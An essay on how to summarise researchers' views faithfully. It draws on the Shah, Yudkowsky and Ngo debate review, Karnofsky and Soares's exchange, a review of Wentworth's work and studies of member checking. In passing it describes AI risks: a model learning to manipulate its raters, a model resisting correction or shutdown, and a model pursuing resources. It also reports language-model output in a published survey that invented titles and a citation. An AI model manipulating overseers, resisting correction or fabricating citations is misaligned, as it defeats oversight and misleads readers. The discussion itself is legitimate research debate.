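Offering the holder a list of possible reasons can also get a fuller answer. The day after the confusion over "prediction", Shah wrote that he still didn't know why Yudkowsky expected an AI's goals to be misaligned. He listed four arguments and asked whether those were the reasons or he was missing something. Yudkowsky replied in February 2022 with two broad reasons that overlapped with Shah's list. One was that training produces goals that merely happen to match the intended one in familiar situations, much as evolution produced humans who don't try to maximise their offspring. The other was that people make systematic mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour, so an AI that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters also earns them. Shah's list had included errors in human feedback, but not this explanation of why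 a perfect learner would still be dangerous.

### The holder's argument or a better one

A summariser who asks all these questions still has to decide whether to restate the view as its holder would put it or as a steelman, the strongest version that anyone can build.

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) prefers the holder's version of a view to an improved one. He wants people to understand a view well enough to describe the beliefs and reasoning behind it correctly, and doesn't care whether they can imitate the holder's jargon. He treats what a person believes as a question of fact, and thinks improving their argument makes that question harder to answer. He still considers such improvement, called steelmanning, useful for thinking up new arguments, as long as people say they are changing the subject.

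Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others had steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky accepted that someone might agree with his conclusion for a different reason and suggest moving on, but said that person should be ready to hear that the original reason matters later in the argument.

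A summary should keep a researcher's reasons as well as their conclusions. For example, a researcher might want a pause in AI development because she thinks nobody knows how to align powerful systems. A summariser who finds this reason weak might write instead that she wants a pause because terrorists could misuse AI. The summary would get her conclusion right, but it would wrongly imply that she would still want a pause if someone solved alignment.

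Zack M. Davis argues the opposite in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024). He thinks people in a discussion usually care more about learning about the world than about what others believe about it. He couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Islam or extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to. If a criticism of his ideas is flawed but fixable, he wants to fix it and consider the better version, since he might learn something. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes.

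Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before criticising them, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. This is a good objection to making restatement compulsory. If it were compulsory, a holder could put off criticism forever by rejecting every restatement. After a few honest attempts, a critic can reasonably publish the latest restatement with the holder's remaining objection to it.

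The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Davis agrees that trying to state someone's view is a useful way to check whether two people are talking past each other, and he would ask someone who kept misrepresenting him to repeat his point back. He also accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning a view make it worse. One reader of his post proposed using steelmanning to engage with positions, and restating views to their holders' satisfaction when dealing with people you want to persuade or work with.

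A summary of a researcher's views should aim to give the view the researcher would state, including reasons the summariser finds weak. Davis's case for steelmanning doesn't count against this, because it assumes that the listener doesn't much care what the other person believes, and readers of a summary do care. His programming comparison suggests marking improvements as the summariser's own, since programmers usually record who changed what. Readers can't otherwise tell which arguments the summariser added, so a summariser with a better argument can put it in a separate opinion, as Shah does in his newsletter.

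A summariser may still be baffled by a view after stating it in a way its holder accepts. One commenter on Bensinger's post was in a discussion where they could pass the other person's ideological Turing test "pretty well" but couldn't steelman them. The commenter could say what the other person would say, but couldn't build a version that seemed reasonable on the commenter's own assumptions, and felt that this was what prevented understanding. A summariser in that position could write something the holder would endorse, but readers with assumptions similar to the summariser's would probably be just as baffled. It would help those readers if the summariser added, as their own comment, which step seems not to follow.

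### When a translation is still faithful

The same commenter described spending more than an hour defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do, against a more religious person. At the end, the religious person said the commenter had to be right in some sense, because humans have free will and yet God knows the future perfectly. The religious person had kept arguing only because they found the commenter's wording very misleading. The commenter thought this was an excellent religious translation of the point, and that trying to translate it earlier would have saved most of the hour.

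The translation showed that both of them thought a person can be free even when there is already a fact about what they will do. To summarize the commenter's view, though, it would need to leave out God, whom the commenter's argument had not mentioned, and include causes. Someone who believed that God foresees our choices although nothing determines them would accept the translation but reject compatibilism.

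A summariser can check any translation by looking for a case in which the original and the translation give different answers. If the case matters to what the summary is about, the translation isn't faithful enough, even if the holder was pleased with it. The commenter recommended something similar for ordinary conversation. If a person with an unfamiliar dialect keeps talking about "cake" but mentions putting it in their purse, the listener should keep a best guess about what "cake" means and keep track of whatever fits that guess worst. The detail that fits worst is usually the most useful one for a summariser to ask the holder about.

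Shah and Soares tried translation twice on the same day. Soares asked Shah to explain, as Soares or Yudkowsky would, which problems would remain if developers decided to have an AI work out what people really want and pursue that. Shah answered in his own terms because it was quicker, and offered to translate if necessary. He wrote that the main difficulty would be getting the AI to care about that target. Developers couldn't train on it directly, and even if they could, the AI might learn a different goal that matched it only in the situations it had trained on. Soares wasn't bothered by Shah's vocabulary and called the answer "passable", but said it left out that a system with the wrong goal will tend to kill you on the first real try.

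The other attempt concerned a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility. Shah wrote that its purpose was to see whether a version of corrigibility could be compatible with the way a powerful planner pursues its goals. Soares replied with a different description. After another round, he said more simply that MIRI had tried to show that the conflict between the two was superficial, and had failed. Shah said this sounded like his original sentence and asked why Soares hadn't agreed with it.

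Soares said that talk of "building" a version and "making" it compatible felt foreign to him. He said Shah might be right that the two descriptions matched, but he couldn't tell whether Shah's wording had lost a distinction that mattered to him. Shah guessed that Soares thought of corrigibility and goal pursuit as two fixed kinds of behaviour, which either overlap or don't, so nobody can make them compatible. Soares said this was one of the main ways the earlier wording had felt wrong, though he didn't fully endorse the new wording either.

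If corrigibility is something people build, a failed attempt suggests trying another design, but if it is a fixed kind of behaviour, the same failure is some evidence that no design will work. Shah's first sentence described the work in the paper reasonably well, but a reader might have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from it than Soares would have accepted.

Translation can also do harm when the original is already clear. Another commenter on Bensinger's post invented a conversation in which Alice says that it is raining. Bob, trying to understand her, replies that she seems to mean some sort of precipitation, possibly from the sky. Alice insists that she means ordinary rain, and Bob asks her to express herself more clearly. If a researcher's sentence is already that plain, the summariser can quote it.

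## Sending the draft to the people summarised

In conversation, a summariser restates one point and the researcher answers immediately. When the summariser sends a draft, the researcher sees the sentences that readers will see, next to the opponent's side of the argument, and can suggest different wording before the summary is final.

On the morning of 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo his planned newsletter summary of their debate and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He said that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than papers or blog posts. Both replied within three hours. MIRI published the draft and the replies in Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion log, so anyone can compare them with the final summary, which appeared in issue 171 of the newsletter eleven weeks after his email (Shah, 2022).

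The debaters were used to having summaries checked. Ngo and Yudkowsky's log includes running summaries that Ngo and Soares kept in Google Docs, along with other people's replies to those summaries.

Shah's draft set out Yudkowsky's argument in four numbered steps, then five points Ngo made and Yudkowsky's answers to them, and finally Shah's own opinion. Yudkowsky objected to five sentences and Ngo to three.

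### What Yudkowsky objected to

The draft introduced the four steps as Yudkowsky's "main argument". He asked people to stop using that phrase for anything he hadn't described that way himself, because he had tailored his answers to Richard Ngo's questions and would have emphasised different points if asked different questions. He said "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" would be fine.

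Shah agreed, but he thought readers would still want to know how much Yudkowsky's overall view depended on the argument. He suggested several possibilities to Yudkowsky. The argument might be one of many nearly independent reasons for pessimism, so that refuting it would change almost nothing. It might be the central reason, with some points emphasised for Ngo's benefit. Or it might be something Yudkowsky rarely thought about that happened to come up. The log contains no answer, and Shah published "His argument in this dialogue". That wording is accurate, but a reader who finds a flaw in the argument can't tell whether it matters to Yudkowsky's overall view.

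Yudkowsky next objected to a sentence saying that we should expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" that AI systems plan towards. He said this was not his ontology, meaning the concepts he uses to divide up the problem. He also disliked the implication of "unless" that he ruled out every solution that works in some other way, and said he doesn't rule out large parts of the space of solutions like that. He suggested saying that we should expect a catastrophe "by default", and Shah used that.

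Shah then noticed that an earlier sentence in the same step used the same idea. It said that selecting AI systems for impressive performance "does not constrain the goals" of their plans. He asked whether he should change that too, and to what, since the argument seemed to need something like it. The log has no answer to this question either, and the sentence was published unchanged in issue 171. The summary of Yudkowsky's argument therefore still includes a concept he had rejected when it appeared two sentences later.

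Yudkowsky's sharpest reply was about alignment research. Ngo had suggested that people might save the world with AI too limited to destroy it, for example by having it do better alignment research. The draft summarised Yudkowsky's answer as "plausible, but seems unlikely", because an AI made of shallow rules of thumb probably won't become a better researcher than people. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". He argued that any research capable of saving the world is dangerously powerful work whatever sort of system does it, and he compared asking for a safely weak system that can do it to asking for water that isn't wet.

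Shah had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had placed Ngo's idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get" in a document about the debate. Shah had left out the comparison with other miracles. Shah guessed Yudkowsky meant that it would still be a miracle. A lottery ticket with two chances in a million is the most plausible winner if every other ticket has one, but it still isn't plausible that it will win.

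Shah's draft also misstated Yudkowsky's reason. It said that limited AI would fail because it is too weak to do the research, whereas Yudkowsky worried that any AI strong enough to do the research is already dangerous. An optimist could answer the draft's objection by building a more capable system, but that would worsen the problem Yudkowsky had in mind. Shah proposed a new sentence, saying that AI which helps enough to make a difference is "almost certainly already dangerous", and published it with a trivial change.

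Yudkowsky's last two objections were to the draft's account of AI that states plans without carrying them out. Shah had him concede that this "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky replied that it is no significant improvement if people are supposed to save the world with the plans, and that if the plans were too weak to have big consequences, the AI would be about as useful as a rock. The draft also had him say that a badly aimed plan is dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal. He found that notion confused and said he would never restate his opinion that way. If someone got stuck on the word "agent", he would ask them to carry on without it.

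Shah cut the concession and the remark about agents. He didn't add the comparison with a rock, so readers learn that Yudkowsky thinks such plans are risky but not that he thinks the safe ones are useless.

### What Ngo objected to, and a question about "plausible"

Ngo mainly wanted to change the term "narrow AI". He had been talking about any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency. That includes an oracle AGI (a general system that only answers questions), which he wouldn't call narrow. He added that not all general intelligences can destroy the world, since humans are general intelligences too. The published version refers to systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency".

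Shah had gone on to explain why such systems might be safe. "We might say", he wrote, that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out its plans to save the world but refuse to carry out plans to destroy it. Ngo did not endorse this, as he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world. Shah deleted the sentence, which looks like his attempt to make sense of Ngo's idea. It was in the list of Ngo's points, so readers would have taken it for Ngo's own view.

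Ngo's remaining correction was smaller. The draft described systems whose aims are "not about outcomes in the real world" and concern only properties of the plans they make. Ngo asked for this to be changed to systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world". The added "just" matters because a system that helps its user and accepts correction still has to care about some outcomes. Shah used Ngo's wording almost exactly.

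Ngo had also read Yudkowsky's reply, which had arrived three minutes before his own. He wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky, in calling "your summarized-Richard-1" implausible, meant that the argument was implausible or that it was a bad summary of Ngo's position. Shah needed to know which he meant, so that he could tell whether to correct Yudkowsky's answer in the draft or his account of Ngo's position.

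Yudkowsky clarified within twenty minutes that he meant the stated position was implausible, whether or not it was a good summary of Ngo's. He said he "wouldn't have presumed" to judge the summary's accuracy on Ngo's behalf.

This is a sensible rule for anyone reviewing a summary of a debate, because opponents know each other's arguments well but are also the people most likely to remember them in a form that suits them. Ngo was less strict. He suggested to Shah that it might be better to describe Yudkowsky as talking about some level of general intelligence that leads to destruction. Shah didn't make the change. In the published version, Yudkowsky still argues that the world either ends or gets rescued when "we reach AGI", a line he had not objected to.

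### From draft to print

The eight objections fall into four kinds. A draft can give a claim the wrong emphasis, express it using a concept foreign to the researcher, state it too strongly or too weakly, or attribute a view the researcher doesn't hold.

| In the draft | Who objected | In issue 171 | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "His main argument" | Yudkowsky | "His argument in this dialogue" | Wrong emphasis |
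| Catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" | Yudkowsky | Catastrophe "by default" | Foreign concept |
| Safe AI that does alignment research is "plausible, but seems unlikely" | Yudkowsky | AI that helps enough is "almost certainly already dangerous" | Wrong strength |
| AI that only states plans "might be an improvement" | Yudkowsky | Shah cut it | Wrong strength |
| Plans are dangerous even if no "agent" wanted the goal | Yudkowsky | Shah cut it | Foreign concept |
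| "Narrow AI" | Ngo | Systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" | Foreign concept |
| People won't carry out a narrow AI's world-destroying plans | Ngo | Shah cut it | False attribution |
| Aims "not about outcomes in the real world" | Ngo | Aims that "aren't just about outcomes in the world" | Wrong strength |

Some of these fit more than one entry in the last column. "Unless" overstated Yudkowsky's claim and put it in someone else's terms, and "narrow AI" covered fewer systems than Ngo had in mind.

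False attribution is the easiest error to repair, because the summariser can delete the sentence without losing any of the person's views. Deleting a concept that the summariser introduced is harder, because it can leave the argument missing a step. Shah faced this problem when he asked what Yudkowsky would say in place of "constrain the goals". Without an answer, he had to either keep a concept Yudkowsky disowned or leave out that step.

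Errors in how strongly a summary states a view are easy to overlook because a single word can cause them, and even a careful check against the source may not reveal them. Anyone who looked up "plausible" would have found it in Yudkowsky's own document. It is probably worth reading through a draft once solely to check "might", "probably", "unlikely" and "just". Errors of emphasis are even harder to catch. A transcript shows how long someone spent on an argument, but in a debate that depends largely on the opponent's questions.

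Review mostly made Yudkowsky's claims sound stronger. It removed one concession ("might be an improvement") and changed a polite "plausible, but seems unlikely" to near-certainty of danger. Only the change from "unless" to "by default" weakened his claim. He objected that Shah had made him sound more accommodating in the debate than he was. Ngo's claims changed in the other direction. The revised summary of his views covered a broader class of systems and dropped the reassuring claim that people would refuse to carry out destructive plans.

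Shah kept the wording of every sentence that neither man had objected to. He published his own opinion with one change, replacing "narrow AI" with "non-scary AI". In both versions he wishes the debate had focused more on the claim that such AI can't do better alignment research, which seems to him a major crux. But he and Yudkowsky had discussed that claim on the afternoon of the emails, when Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples and Shah suggested AI that labels the parts of a neural network in terms people can understand, rewrites the network as readable code, or searches for inputs that make it behave badly.

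Yudkowsky replied that people who talk about AI helping with alignment switch between three very different ideas of that help. One is a system clever enough to hand over a textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough to matter but would kill you. Another is help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. The third is clever new tricks for interpreting networks, which had always been the plan and which he didn't expect to be enough. Shah said he definitely meant the third, and found it revealing that "this is not in fact the crux of disagreement". He may have meant something narrower than the claim in his opinion, or may not have gone back to the draft. Nobody else could correct the opinion, because reviewers of a summary check how it presents their own views, and the opinion was Shah's.

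### Scoring the draft

A simple way to score a draft is to divide the number of attributed claims that the person accepts by the number of claims attributed to them:

acceptance = claims accepted ÷ claims attributed

If each sentence in the summary counts as one claim, Shah's draft attributed 17 claims to Yudkowsky and 7 to Ngo. Yudkowsky objected to 5 and Ngo to 3. Yudkowsky therefore accepted 71% of his claims and Ngo 57%, and together they accepted 16 of 24, or 67%.

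The score depends on what counts as a claim. If each numbered point counts as one claim, the phrase "main argument" counts as another, and Yudkowsky's joint answer to Ngo's third and fourth points counts as one, there are 13 claims. Objections apply to 6 of them, so the score drops to 54%. Neither figure is the right one, so a summariser who wants to compare drafts has to decide what counts as a claim before sending them out.

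The score also counts a sentence as accepted if the person doesn't object to it. Yudkowsky didn't say he agreed with the other 12 sentences, and at least one of them contained the idea of constraining goals. An objection to one sentence can apply to several. "Narrow" appeared in four places in the draft, including Yudkowsky's answer and Shah's opinion, although Ngo objected to it as a description of his own view. The score gives every objection the same weight, so a misplaced "main" lowers it as much as a belief the person never held.

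Omissions are a much bigger problem, because a summariser can raise the acceptance score by saying less. A summary consisting only of "Yudkowsky is pessimistic about AI" would score 100%.

Shah's draft had an omission that neither reviewer mentioned. On the evening of the emails, Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected an AI's planning skill to carry over from training to new and more dangerous situations, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah said he wasn't clear why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly. Yudkowsky asked whether he had read the part of the debate with Ngo that explained why accepting correction runs counter to powerful planning, and Soares's example of planning to get a laser beam past fog. Shah had read both, and said he should have predicted that answer.

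All of this gets half a sentence in the draft, where Ngo's proposals "tend to make consequentialist reasoning weaker". That accurately reports one of Yudkowsky's views, so he had no reason to cross it out. But a reader would learn very little from it about why he expected correction to fail, even though the argument it condenses was the first one he gave when Shah asked.

A second number can catch this:

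coverage = important points included ÷ important points the person names

Before the researcher sees the draft, the summariser has to ask her to list the points that any fair account of her view would need, since reviewers tend to focus on what a draft already covers. If she lists ten points and the summary consists of four of them, all of which she accepts, its acceptance is 100% but its coverage is 40%. A short summary can't be expected to cover every point, but she and the summariser can at least choose together which ones to leave out.

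### Review that ends in disagreement

Shah and the debaters had few remaining disagreements about the wording. In two cases from 2023, the summarisers wanted to criticise a view as well as report it, and the person summarised still disagreed with them when the account came out.

In late 2022, Karnofsky shared drafts of his blog series on AI risk with Soares. Soares later posted his response to one of them, about why AI safety seems hard to measure, as *Truth and Advantage* (2023). Karnofsky thought the problems Soares raised were rather beside the point of the post, but he wanted to understand them, so the two discussed them at length on Slack. Little of the discussion reached the final version.

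Karnofsky (2023) wrote up his exchange with Nate Soares in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and the two revised the text until they were both reasonably happy with how it described the problem and their disagreement. They probably spent more time on the summary than on the exchange. Karnofsky thought this made sense, because trying to state something briefly is a good way to find misunderstandings.

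They agreed on what makes an AI dangerous. It has to be powerful and pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. It also has to be unreliable about avoiding obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They disagreed about whether people could train an AI to do really valuable alignment research without creating one that fits this description.

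To make the question precise, Karnofsky imagined a training process he thought was on the safe side. Developers build a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, then train it a little more to act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice.

Soares expected even this to go wrong. Valuable research would take Alice into situations unlike anything in the training data. To predict what she does there, the model would have to learn her habits of clearing obstacles, building general knowledge and rethinking her aims. Those habits show up everywhere in human behaviour, so the model would learn them well. It would have far less chance to learn what stops Alice from doing terrible things in very strange situations, because she has rarely been in them. The model could therefore become dangerous before it became safe. Karnofsky accepted this was possible, but thought useful research might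 need much less reflection and ambition than Soares supposed. He put Soares's confidence at around 85% and his own well below that.

Soares reviewed the whole post, and Karnofsky printed Soares's verdicts next to the relevant sections. Soares said the section on shared premises "seems broadly right". He also broadly endorsed two long sections describing his own reasoning, though he wouldn't have used the same words in quite the same ways. Where the difference mattered, as with what it means for an AI to "aim" at something, Karnofsky said he was using the word in his own sense. Readers can therefore see that the concepts are partly Karnofsky's and that Soares didn't object to them. Issue 171 has no such note about the phrase "constrain the goals".

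Soares also volunteered the kind of information that Shah had wanted from Yudkowsky. He noted that he is very confident things will go badly because there are many separate ways to fail, including this one, and not because he is very confident in this one argument. A reader who finds Karnofsky's objections convincing therefore knows not to expect Soares to become an optimist.

Karnofsky quoted Soares at length where Soares had no written argument for his confidence. Soares described a game in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, and an opponent answers that some situation in the training data would have corrected it. He then proposes a subtler failure, and so on. His confidence came from playing both sides in his head, and he suspected this was a frustrating answer. Karnofsky followed the quotation with his own paraphrase, which Soares endorsed and added to.

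Karnofsky still criticised Soares in the post that Soares had reviewed. He wrote that he broadly didn't trust Soares to have thought about the matter as well as Soares believed he had. He had discussed related questions with several machine-learning researchers, and he thought they had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was very unsure about this. The two also published what might change their minds. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should reconsider if fairly ordinary AI systems, still silly in many ways, produced serious alignment research without going anywhere dangerous. Soares was less hopeful that this would give a clear signal, because he regards a lot of work that others admire as hopeless.

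### What a reviewer knows that the text doesn't show

The other case concerns John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who spent several years developing the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, many different minds, including people and AI systems, will learn similar concepts because the world's structure makes certain summaries useful. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear turns from any small patch of it, so its speed is useful to almost anyone studying the gear, while the exact motion of one atom rarely is.

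Wentworth had spread the theory over many informal posts. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, broke it into nine claims, wrote out formal proofs of two theorems and criticised the whole programme. They met Wentworth to confirm that they understood him, and showed him a draft. They told readers which sections described his views and which gave their own, and warned that they might still have misunderstood some of his.

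The conversations turned up things that nobody could have learned from his posts:

- In a 2022 update, he had mentioned a proof that the fine detail of a system follows a simple family of probability distributions once you know the right summary. He told them the proof was wrong, and put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%.
- The first theorem in another of his posts had an incorrect proof sketch and might also be false.
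- He was less confident in one of the nine claims, about how to define redundant information mathematically, than in most of the others.
- He had a newer version of one theorem that he hadn't published.

A summary faithful to the 2022 update would have reported a promising proof and misrepresented what Wentworth believed by 2023. Sending out the draft corrected this, but readers have to take the account of his current beliefs on trust because it rests on private conversations. Anyone who checks the update will find it more hopeful than the review.

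On one point, Wentworth's review of the draft didn't settle even what he meant. He distinguished between a natural abstraction and the best estimate of it that the physical world allows. For example, the temperature of a gas differs very slightly from the average energy of the particles in one part of it. Chan and colleagues quoted his explanation in a footnote, said they weren't sure they fully understood it, and moved on because they thought it made little difference to the rest. Quoting him and admitting their doubt seems better than writing a paraphrase that neither side could vouch for.

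Chan and colleagues also printed their disagreements with Wentworth. He had written that it was now "basically proven" that a much simpler summary can capture everything about a physical system that matters far away. In the same passage, he said nobody had yet addressed how large the summary would be. They replied that the size of the summary was the whole point of the claim. They also rejected his estimate that the core theory was 80% settled, and worried that he had run no major experiments on a hypothesis he considered mainly empirical.

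Wentworth answered in the comments. He agreed that he had been overexcited about "basically proven" and had made too strong a claim. He defended his informal style by arguing that it is a mistake to formalise something before you know the right way to do it. One of the three reviewers replied that they hadn't realised from his posts that he thought of his results this way. The review could have included this fact about his view, but it came out only after publication.

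Later, one of the three was proud of the list of claims, which Wentworth seemed mostly to agree with, but regretted how they had handled the disagreement. The two sides hadn't seemed to disagree much in the comments, but the reviewer found Wentworth's writing about the programme "wildly more optimistic" than their own view, and thought the review hadn't made this clear enough. People can agree on each sentence and still have very different ideas of how well a research programme is going. Someone checking a draft sentence by sentence is unlikely to notice this, so a summariser should probably ask about the overall impression separately.

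### Fifty reviewers

Karnofsky had plenty of time and only one person to satisfy, whereas Arb Research, a consultancy, covered a whole field in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), its third annual survey of technical research. The survey organises about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and asked readers to report mistakes in the comments.

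Ten friends who work in AI safety read the 80-page draft. The team then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. There were 70 agendas, so some reviewers would have had to read more than one entry for all of them to be covered. For most of the agendas that seemed to have published nothing that year, the team also asked people involved whether it had missed any work. That question is easy to answer because a title or a link is enough.

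Mistakes still got through. A commenter familiar with AE Studio's work pointed out that all three publications listed in the company's entry had invented titles, though the links led to real work under other names. The entry also cited a critique that seemed not to exist, with a web address that looked like a placeholder from a language model. According to the methods section of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the team had limited language models to one simple task at a time, including some formatting, and had watched the results closely.

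Someone from AE Studio would have immediately seen that the titles were wrong, as the commenter did. A general reader of an 80-page document had little reason to doubt them, since they sounded like the company's work. The number of people who read a draft is therefore a poor guide to how well they checked any one entry. For a short entry about a single group, one reader from that group is a better check than ten from outside it.

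### What review costs

Shah's newsletter shows why many summarisers skip this step. In 2019 each weekly issue took him about 15 hours. When he asked readers how to improve it, one said they would be more inclined to comment on his summaries if mistakes could still be corrected before the email went out, because many subscribers read only the email and would never see a comment on a forum. Shah said this made sense and he would think about how to do it.

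He couldn't rely on readers to correct him afterwards, because apart from one colleague he often talked to, he heard from someone about the newsletter's content perhaps once every three or four weeks. By 2021 he was often showing authors the summaries of their work before publishing them, and they were usually happy apart from specific nitpicks. In the Yudkowsky and Ngo emails, for example, most of the nitpicks concern a few words, but others correct a belief wrongly attributed to Ngo and a mistaken account of why Yudkowsky rejected one of Ngo's main proposals.

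Waiting for replies to a short summary probably takes less time than it might seem. Yudkowsky and Ngo needed a morning. Karnofsky and Soares started in late 2022 and published in March 2023, but their post is many pages long and they were working out what they disagreed about as they went.

Busy reviewers are a more serious difficulty, especially in a second round. Yudkowsky answered the draft promptly, but the log contains no reply to the two questions Shah sent back, and both unanswered questions affected the published text. Shah's questions were open-ended, and for the one about goals he might have done better to send two finished sentences and ask Yudkowsky to pick one. A summariser can also send each person only the sentences about them, with the passage each sentence is based on, and say what will happen if they don't reply. A message such as "I'll publish on Friday and say that you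 haven't confirmed this part" is fair to both the researcher and the readers.

The person summarised may also press for softer wording, or the summariser may soften it in advance to avoid an awkward email. Interview researchers call this kind of review member checking and have studied how much it changes. There is little sign of softening in these cases. Shah changed one word of his opinion, Karnofsky kept his blunt remark about Soares, and Wentworth's faulty proofs appear in the review with his name on them. But these people chose to publish their disagreements, and there is no record of drafts that someone talked a critic out of publishing.

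Separating sentences that report the researcher's views from sentences that criticise them reduces the pressure. Soares could correct any sentence that began "Nate thinks", but not Karnofsky's reasons for doubting him. It helps to tell the reviewer this when sending the draft, so they don't spend an hour rewriting the criticism.

Readers should check how a summary describes its review. Karnofsky wrote that Soares had reviewed the post in full, and printed Soares's comments on each part. Chan and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed their understanding with Wentworth and shared a draft with him, which doesn't mean that he approved every sentence or even read them all. An acknowledgement that thanks someone for comments is even weaker evidence of endorsement, since the comments may have been objections that the writer ignored.

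## What other fields have measured about review by the person described

Shah, Karnofsky and the three reviewers of Wentworth's theory published some record of what happened when they showed a draft to the person it described. Nobody knows how typical their cases are. Since at least the 1980s, interview researchers have shown participants their transcript or the researcher's findings and asked for corrections, a practice called member checking. A few have counted the changes people ask for.

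An interviewer can ask for a check at several levels:

- Transcript: the interviewee reads their own words and corrects anything the typist misheard.
- Quotations: the interviewee sees the passages the researcher wants to print and can refuse some of them, for instance because colleagues in a small field would recognise the speaker.
- Interpretation: the interviewee reads what the researcher concluded, either from that one interview or from everybody's interviews together.

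Approval of one stage of a study is little evidence about the next. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) points out that an interviewee who approves a transcript has confirmed its accuracy, which does not support the analysis that follows.

The best-known argument for member checking comes from Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, who wrote in the 1980s, when interview researchers were trying to show that their work was as rigorous as research with numbers. They held that findings are credible if they accurately describe or interpret people's experience. An interviewer usually collects and analyses the data, so the interviewer's beliefs can displace the participant's, and the participant is well placed to notice. Some journal reviewers now treat member checking as compulsory. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a guide from December 2025, lists the belief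 that it is compulsory among ten common misperceptions.

### What interviewees change

Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, counted the changes interviewees made when they reviewed their own transcripts. Hagens interviewed 51 officials, health leaders, experts and advocates about cancer screening policy in five Canadian provinces. A professional transcribed the recordings, and Hagens checked each transcript against the audio before emailing it to the interviewee. Only 22 replied. Six wanted no changes, and the other 16 made 342 in total.

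| Change | Number | Interviewees who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a typing error or filled a gap | 39 | 11 |
| Added a detail they had forgotten in the interview | 11 | 9 |
| Corrected a detail they had got wrong | 6 | 4 |
| Reworded a statement | 204 | 12 |
| Deleted a statement | 39 | 7 |
| Added a new statement | 43 | 7 |

Only the changes in the first row made the transcript a better record of the conversation. Most people who revised their transcript made it less accurate, which lowered its fidelity to the text. They may still have raised its fidelity to the belief, since someone who replaces a clumsy sentence with a clear one may be stating what they meant all along. Three interviewees made 130 of the 204 rewordings, so the totals partly reflect a few people's editing habits.

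Hagens and colleagues also lost some of their data because of the review. The deleted passages were mostly opinions, and two people removed comments that were particularly important or controversial. Under the study's ethics rules, the researchers then couldn't use the deleted material. However, two people added substantial new insights.

Hagens and colleagues concluded that sending every interviewee a full transcript is probably not worth it for accuracy alone. Hagens's check against the audio had already caught the vast majority of typing errors, and some interviewees admitted they hadn't read the transcript carefully because it was too long. The researchers recommend checking the recording first, then asking particular people about particular gaps, such as the spelling of a name. They make an exception for mistakes the interviewee made while speaking. If an interviewee names the wrong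 doctor, the transcript will still match the recording, and probably only the interviewee can spot the mistake.

Birt and colleagues checked interpretation instead. They had interviewed 63 people with newly diagnosed melanoma about how they came to seek help. Months later, they summarised their findings from the interviews in a four-page document with anonymous quotations and spaces for comments. They sent it to 50 of the participants, leaving out 13 who had died, were too ill or might have moved. Twenty-eight people returned it. Almost all of them agreed with almost all of the findings, though a couple said that two of the statements didn't fit their experience. The team had planned to reanalyse any theme that participants couldn't recognise, but found no need to.

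This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One item was the statement that people "sometimes seem to think" a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor. A patient who went to the doctor the same day could agree, because the statement is about what other people sometimes think. One respondent wrote "not in my case", which doesn't contradict the statement.

What participants are asked to do may matter as much as the wording. In *Giving an account of patients' experience* (2022), a study of hip and knee osteoarthritis, participants read a one-page summary of the themes and all agreed with it. The researchers changed nothing. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies* (2025), a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, six participants worked through the analysis with the researchers, laying out concepts and connections with coloured markers and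 paper. Their comments led the team to revise concepts that didn't fit and merge ideas that overlapped. Two studies aren't enough to show why the results differed, but people who build or rearrange an account have more chances to discover that they disagree with it than people who only approve one.

David Thomas, of the University of Auckland, reviewed the literature on member checks in 2017 and found little evidence that they had improved research findings. He thought they were unlikely to be relevant to research that aims at general theory, but saw good uses for them elsewhere, such as getting someone's approval for a quotation or case study when the researcher can't guarantee anonymity.

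There is little evidence that review improves accuracy, but that doesn't show it is ineffective. Hagens and Birt offered everyone they could reach the chance to comment, so neither had a comparison group that could show how much accuracy the review added. A fairer test would be to write 40 summaries, send a random 20 to the people summarised, and have independent readers compare all 40 with their sources, though this would measure only fidelity to the text.

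Some researchers no longer treat member checking mainly as a test of accuracy. In *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) took their findings about the pressures behind conservation crime back to people living and working around a national park in Vietnam. After 18 sessions with 88 people, they concluded that member checking was most valuable for dialogue and shared understanding, not for confirming truth. That conclusion fits the makeup of the sessions, since 52 of the participants had not taken part in the earlier fieldwork. They could judge whether the findings matched life in their village, but not whether the researchers had understood the original interviews.

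### Politeness, image and changes of mind

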